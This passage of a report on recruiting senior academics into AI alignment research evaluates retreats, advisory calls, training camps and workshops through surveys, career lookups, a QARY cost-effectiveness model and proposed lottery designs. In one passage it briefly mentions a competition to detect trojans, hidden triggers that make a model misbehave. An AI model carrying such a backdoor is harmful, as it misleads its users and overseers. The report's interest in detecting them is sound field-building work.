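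Aaronson found a possible counterexample in the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. Take a number N that is the product of two primes p and q, and let f(x) be the remainder when b^x is divided by N, for some fixed b. Anyone who knows x can also compute the remainder for other bases, such as c^x. The remainder when x is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) is a good summary of x. If N is 33, for example, then (p − 1)(q − 1) is 2 × 10 = 20. An x of 1,000,003 leaves a remainder of 3, so 5^x leaves the same remainder as 5³ = 125, which is 26. But nobody knows how to find that summary for a large N without first finding p and q, and RSA is secure only if finding them is hard. Aaronson hasn't shown that no other short summary would work, and the example would fail against a quantum computer, but it turned an alignment researcher's vague question into one that any cryptographer could work on.

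Aaronson's blog and his existing tie to Christiano, a former student, did more than any meeting to bring him into alignment. Personal ties have also shaped who works on his problems. Sam Gunn, who like Dunbar was an undergraduate in Austin, went on to work on watermarks and is now a doctoral student at Berkeley. Aaronson had said that money wasn't the main thing that would persuade him, and the order of events supports this, but money has probably done a lot to keep him in the field and let him bring in students.

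The three-year grant may run out before those students finish. If it began when his leave ended in 2024, it will end in about 2027, when a doctoral student who joined in autumn 2026 will have several years left.

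## How the outcomes of these meetings have been measured

Aaronson and the physicist who visited ARC both published accounts of how they came to alignment, but most attendees never do. Finding out how often a meeting leads to lasting work requires asking participants later or looking up what they did next. No organiser or funder appears to have published such a follow-up for a meeting of senior academics. The closest evidence comes from events and training programs for people who mostly already wanted to work on AI safety, and from one-to-one calls with experienced researchers.

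### A retreat, four months later

In 2023 Magdalena Wache, an independent safety researcher, co-organised a three-day unconference in Berlin for 67 people. All worked on AI safety or intended to, and about half were students. In a form at the end, participants said they met an average of 6.7 new people they would feel comfortable asking for a small professional favour, such as comments on a draft. Many said the most valuable part was the one-to-one conversations, for which the organisers had reserved several slots.

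Four months later, Wache asked everyone a single open question about how the retreat had affected them. Thirty-six people (54%) replied. Of these, 26 said they had made useful connections and seven said they had started research collaborations with people from the retreat. Her counts exclude anything people said they would have done anyway.

The seven people who reported starting a collaboration were 19% of those who replied, or 10% of all participants if nobody else started one. The true figure is probably closer to 10%, since people with nothing to report have less reason to reply, though some busy collaborators may have ignored the email. There may also have been fewer than seven collaborations, because two people could have described the same project.

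Four months is too soon to tell whether any of this lasted. A project that began in the first month may have stalled by the sixth, and few papers get through peer review that fast. Following up this early also misses successes, because people from different fields seem to take longer to start working together. Wache suspected that her question was also biased towards concrete results, which people remember more easily than gradual changes such as feeling part of a community.

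The survey gives some reason to trust what people say as they leave. At the end of the retreat, nine participants said they wanted to start a project because of it. Wache expected about five to follow through, but more than nine people started one. This group had few other commitments, though. Five applied to MATS, the training program, and one quit a job to move into safety, steps a tenured professor is unlikely to take after a weekend. Wache wanted more senior people at the next retreat and planned to recruit them by approaching institutions directly.

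### Who answers the survey

Percentages from these surveys depend heavily on the denominator. Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective* reports 400 registrations for a four-day online event, with 60 to 100 people taking part in sessions and 19 answering the survey. About 11% of respondents, or two people, called it "a game changer". Those two were 2–3% of participants and 0.5% of registrants. The organisers also estimated that the event created 30 to 100 lasting connections, based on an average of 1.8 per respondent. Respondents' own connections total about 34, so the upper estimate assumes that dozens of people who didn't reply made as many on average.

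The follow-up of people most similar to an Alignment Workshop's audience comes from Arkose, a non-profit that Vael Gates founded after the 2022 interviews with AI researchers. Arkose emailed people who had published at the main machine learning conferences and offered them a call about AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held calls with 311 experienced researchers and engineers, averaging 37 minutes each. Arkose wrote in its closing announcement that 78% of them said the call had sped up their involvement in safety, but noted in a footnote that this was 78% of the 52% who filled in the form. That is about 41% of everyone who had a call.

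The people who took the calls had also selected themselves, since only 2.3% of those Arkose emailed responded. For every 1,000 researchers it approached, perhaps nine later said that the call had sped them up. Workshops have the same problem when only sympathetic professors reply to the invitation, but organisers usually don't publish how many they invited.

"Sped up" is also a weak result for somebody trying to recruit outsiders, because it implies that the person was already moving toward the field. In an earlier breakdown of 86 replies, Arkose found that 62% reported gaining up to three months, 14% reported gaining between three and twelve, and three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of direction. People answered straight after the call, so they were guessing about their own future. Arkose also sent a form after six months, but only 12 people had filled it in by the time of its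 funding application, after 223 calls. Five of them had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. The 12 probably weren't typical of everyone who had a call, though the result would be excellent if they were.

Follow-ups can get high response rates, even from busy researchers. Nearly everyone Gates emailed months after the 2022 interviews replied, some after reminders. People find it easier to ignore a form from an organisation than a question from someone they have talked to for an hour.

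Those replies also show that organisers can't easily tell on the day who will act. According to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, none of the 12 people who reported a new action at work had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. An organiser who stayed in touch only with the guests who seemed keen would have missed all of them. Asking people whether they had changed their mind about something during the conversation worked better. Those who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), and nobody who said they hadn't changed their mind reported a new action. Gates tested a large number of correlations without correcting for how many there were, so the question is worth trying at a workshop, but its predictive value isn't established.

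### Looking up careers

Researchers can avoid the problem of low survey response by checking public records, as the consultancy Arb Research did for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into teams with a mentor for a few weeks of research. Only 24 of the camp's 249 participants, about 10%, had answered Arb's survey. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of respondents, but 1.6% of all participants if nobody else would have said the same.

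Arb's researchers also looked up 101 people from three earlier camps, whether or not they had answered. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%. Arb settled on an estimate of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. At 100 participants and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

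The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and the researcher Arb names as typical of those the camp produced is one of Arb's co-founders. Even so, it is the most careful public estimate for any program in the field, because it starts from a list of everyone in three camps and tries to exclude people who were already headed into alignment research. That correction cut the count by more than half, and it would probably matter at least as much at a workshop whose speakers mostly work on alignment already.

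The 5–10% rate doesn't apply to professors. The participants were mostly early in their careers and spent weeks on a project, rather than two days listening to talks. Arb also assumed that established researchers gain nothing from the camp after it ends, so its method would count no benefit for the people workshop organisers want to attract. Its test doesn't work for professors either, because they will already have many publications before the meeting. An evaluator would have to look for a change of topic or co-authors, which is harder to judge than a first paper.

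Larger datasets on junior people also leave unclear what would have happened without the programs. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* used the public profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships and found, on preliminary figures, that around 80% still worked in AI safety. Its author was still looking for help estimating how many would have done so without a fellowship. MATS surveys its alumni, but *Do AI safety talent programmes work* objects that 46% replied, that MATS counted "possibly" and "probably" answers together as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and that there was no comparison group. A later survey had 123 respondents, and the analysis done for MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are over-represented.

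Self-reports can also credit several programs with the same result. MATS lists Timaeus among the organisations its alumni connect with the program, but the singular learning theory summit may also have helped start it. If MATS, the summit's organisers and the early donors each counted Timaeus as their own result, a funder adding up their reports would count it three times.

### Putting a price on a professor

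*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) is the most explicit attempt to estimate the value of events for established researchers. It models three programs connected with NeurIPS: a social, a workshop, and a competition to detect trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model. For each participant, the model calculates

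QARYs = E × A × ∫ L(t) R(t) P(t) D(t) S(t) dt, over 60 years

E is the value of the person's role compared with a scientist's, A is ability, L is time spent on research, R is the relevance of the topic, P is productivity, D is the discount for work done later, and S is the chance that the person is still in AI. An event's benefit is the total with the event minus the total without it.

| Program | Cost | Extra QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
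|---|---|---|---|
| Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a scientist to study trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a doctoral student to do so for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

On these figures, a social is about 170 times as cost-effective as hiring a scientist. Most of the difference comes from the cost per person, which is about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $500,000 for the scientist. The social's budget covers about 350 people, so the model's estimate averages 0.4 QARYs per person. The staff counted anyone they thought had stayed for more than five minutes.

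The model also weights people by seniority, giving a professor 10, a scientist 1, and an engineer or current doctoral student 0.1. One professor therefore counts as much as 100 students until the students graduate. This favours events that attract professors, provided the events change what those professors work on.

The size of the change in research relevance is the weakest assumption. For the competition, the staff assumed that half of the contenders' research was already on trojans, which they rated at 10 times the relevance of adversarial robustness, and that the other half had a relevance of 0.1. If the competition moves 2% of all this research to trojans, average relevance rises from 5.05 to 5.15. The assumed long-term effects of the social and workshop are about the same size, 0.05 to 0.1. An effect that size would require one attendee in every 100 to 200 to switch permanently from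 an irrelevant topic to one rated at 10, if everybody else carried on as before.

Nobody measured this, so the staff asked people in the field for their impressions and adjusted the answers to make them consistent, which they call "not a robust method". They note that two plausible views about relevance can produce results that differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The social would be worth almost nothing if it changed nobody's research, even if many professors came.

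The staff also counted research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research today, reasoning that early work shapes a young field. At that rate, 60 equal years of research are worth about as much as five years done now. The discount, falling productivity and people leaving AI together cut the estimates for all three programs by a factor of about 14, so their order doesn't change. The discount does matter for a professor who needs three years to finish existing projects and recruit students, because the work that follows is worth only about half as much.

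### What funders have published

For meetings aimed at senior academics, the public record gives little beyond the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy announced its grant for the New Orleans Alignment Workshop in two sentences. Its *University of California Berkeley AI alignment workshop* records $26,000 for a small meeting of experts in social choice theory and alignment, organised by the Berkeley professor Wesley Holliday. The notice doesn't give the number of participants, and the money also paid for a co-organiser to attend three machine learning conferences, so the cost per participant can't be calculated. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of either meeting. Its review of FLI's 2015 program covered the grants rather than the conference in Puerto Rico. The impact section of FAR.AI's *Alignment Workshop* page describes the benefits only in general terms,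 such as bringing varied perspectives together.

Funders may have better evidence in private. Arkose said it couldn't share all its analysis publicly, and cited data privacy as the reason for withholding individual successes. Privacy is a good reason not to name a professor who is reconsidering a career, but organisers could still publish totals.

An Arkose call, 37 minutes with one adviser, cost about $1,000, including the work of finding people to talk to. The two-day workshop in New Orleans cost about the same, at roughly $1,100 in grant money per participant. Which was better value depends on the share of guests who moved into alignment because of the workshop, and nobody knows that share. If it was one in 100, roughly the rate assumed in the Center for AI Safety's model of its own events, each recruit would cost $110,000. If it was one in ten, the top of Arb's range for the camp, each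 would cost $11,000.

### A test that organisers could run

Organisers could measure a meeting's effect by admitting some applicants by lottery. FAR.AI and ILIAD, which have both had to turn people away, could accept the applicants they are sure about, then choose at random among those they consider equally qualified. This would do the meeting little harm, because the organisers had no good way of choosing between those people anyway. The applicants who won and lost the draw would differ only by chance, so prior interest and general excitement about AI would affect both groups equally.

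Invitation-only meetings could run a randomised comparison without rejecting anybody. The organisers would list twice as many suitable researchers as they have places for, invite a random half this year, and invite the rest to a later meeting. The comparison ends when the second group attends, so the meetings should be at least a year apart, and preferably two.

Before the draw, the organisers would record what each person had already published on alignment and with whom, so that they could analyse newcomers separately. They would also write down what counts as success, for example a joint paper, grant, post or organisation with anybody on a fixed list of alignment researchers that is still active after a year. The list has to include researchers who weren't at the meeting, because people who lost the draw may have found collaborators elsewhere, as political scientists did when a hurricane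 cancelled their conference. To limit relabelling, somebody who doesn't know who attended should read the abstracts and decide whether the work is about alignment.

The evaluators would check grants, posts and preprints after one year, and published papers after two or three. They would compare everyone offered a place, including those who didn't attend, with everyone not offered one, because people who cancel are probably less interested.

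The sample depends on how large an effect the organisers hope to find. If a share p₀ of the people who lost the draw start a lasting collaboration, and a share p₁ of those who won it do, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes that 5% would start a collaboration without the meeting, which is a guess, and that each workshop draws lots for 50 of its places.

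| Share with a place who collaborate | People needed in each group | Workshops needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 140 | 3 |
| 10% | 430 | 9 |
| 7.4% (the gain the hurricane study found) | 1,600 | 32 |
| 6% (one extra person in 100) | 8,200 | Over 160 |

FAR.AI has held seven workshops in under three years, so it could detect the largest of these effects with about a year's events, and the next largest if it held more workshops or pooled its results with other organisers'. If a fifth of the people offered places didn't come, the gain in the first row would shrink from ten percentage points to eight, and each group would need about 200 people instead of 140. No organiser could realistically detect the one-in-100 effect that makes the Center for AI Safety's social look cheap. A null result from three workshops would rule out only a large effect, and a meeting with a smaller effect could still be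 well worth its cost.

A lottery measures the effect only on applicants near the cut-off. Organisers will always accept a Turing Award winner, so if most of a workshop's value comes from two or three such guests, the lottery won't measure it. Lotteries also require rejecting qualified people. Wache closed applications for the Berlin retreat early, partly to avoid turning away good people, and thought she would otherwise have had about 50 more qualified applicants. They would have made a useful comparison group, but rejecting them would have disappointed many people in a small field.

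Organisers who don't want a lottery could compare their guests with the people who narrowly missed an invitation. This gives weaker evidence than a lottery, because the near misses were presumably a little less promising or less well connected. Evaluators could check for this by comparing the two groups' publications in the years before the meeting. If the guests were already moving towards alignment faster, a later difference would be poor evidence that the meeting had an effect. In 2023, staff at the Center for AI Safety similarly recommended that future assessments compare participants' research records before and after an event with those of a control population.

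One advantage of this method is that nobody has to wait for results. The San Francisco workshop of February 2023 had about 55 guests who didn't speak, and more than three years of their papers are now public. If the organisers kept a list of the people they almost invited, one assistant could look up both groups in a few weeks, with no survey and no missing replies. But with 55 people in each group, the comparison would probably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 5% to 23%.
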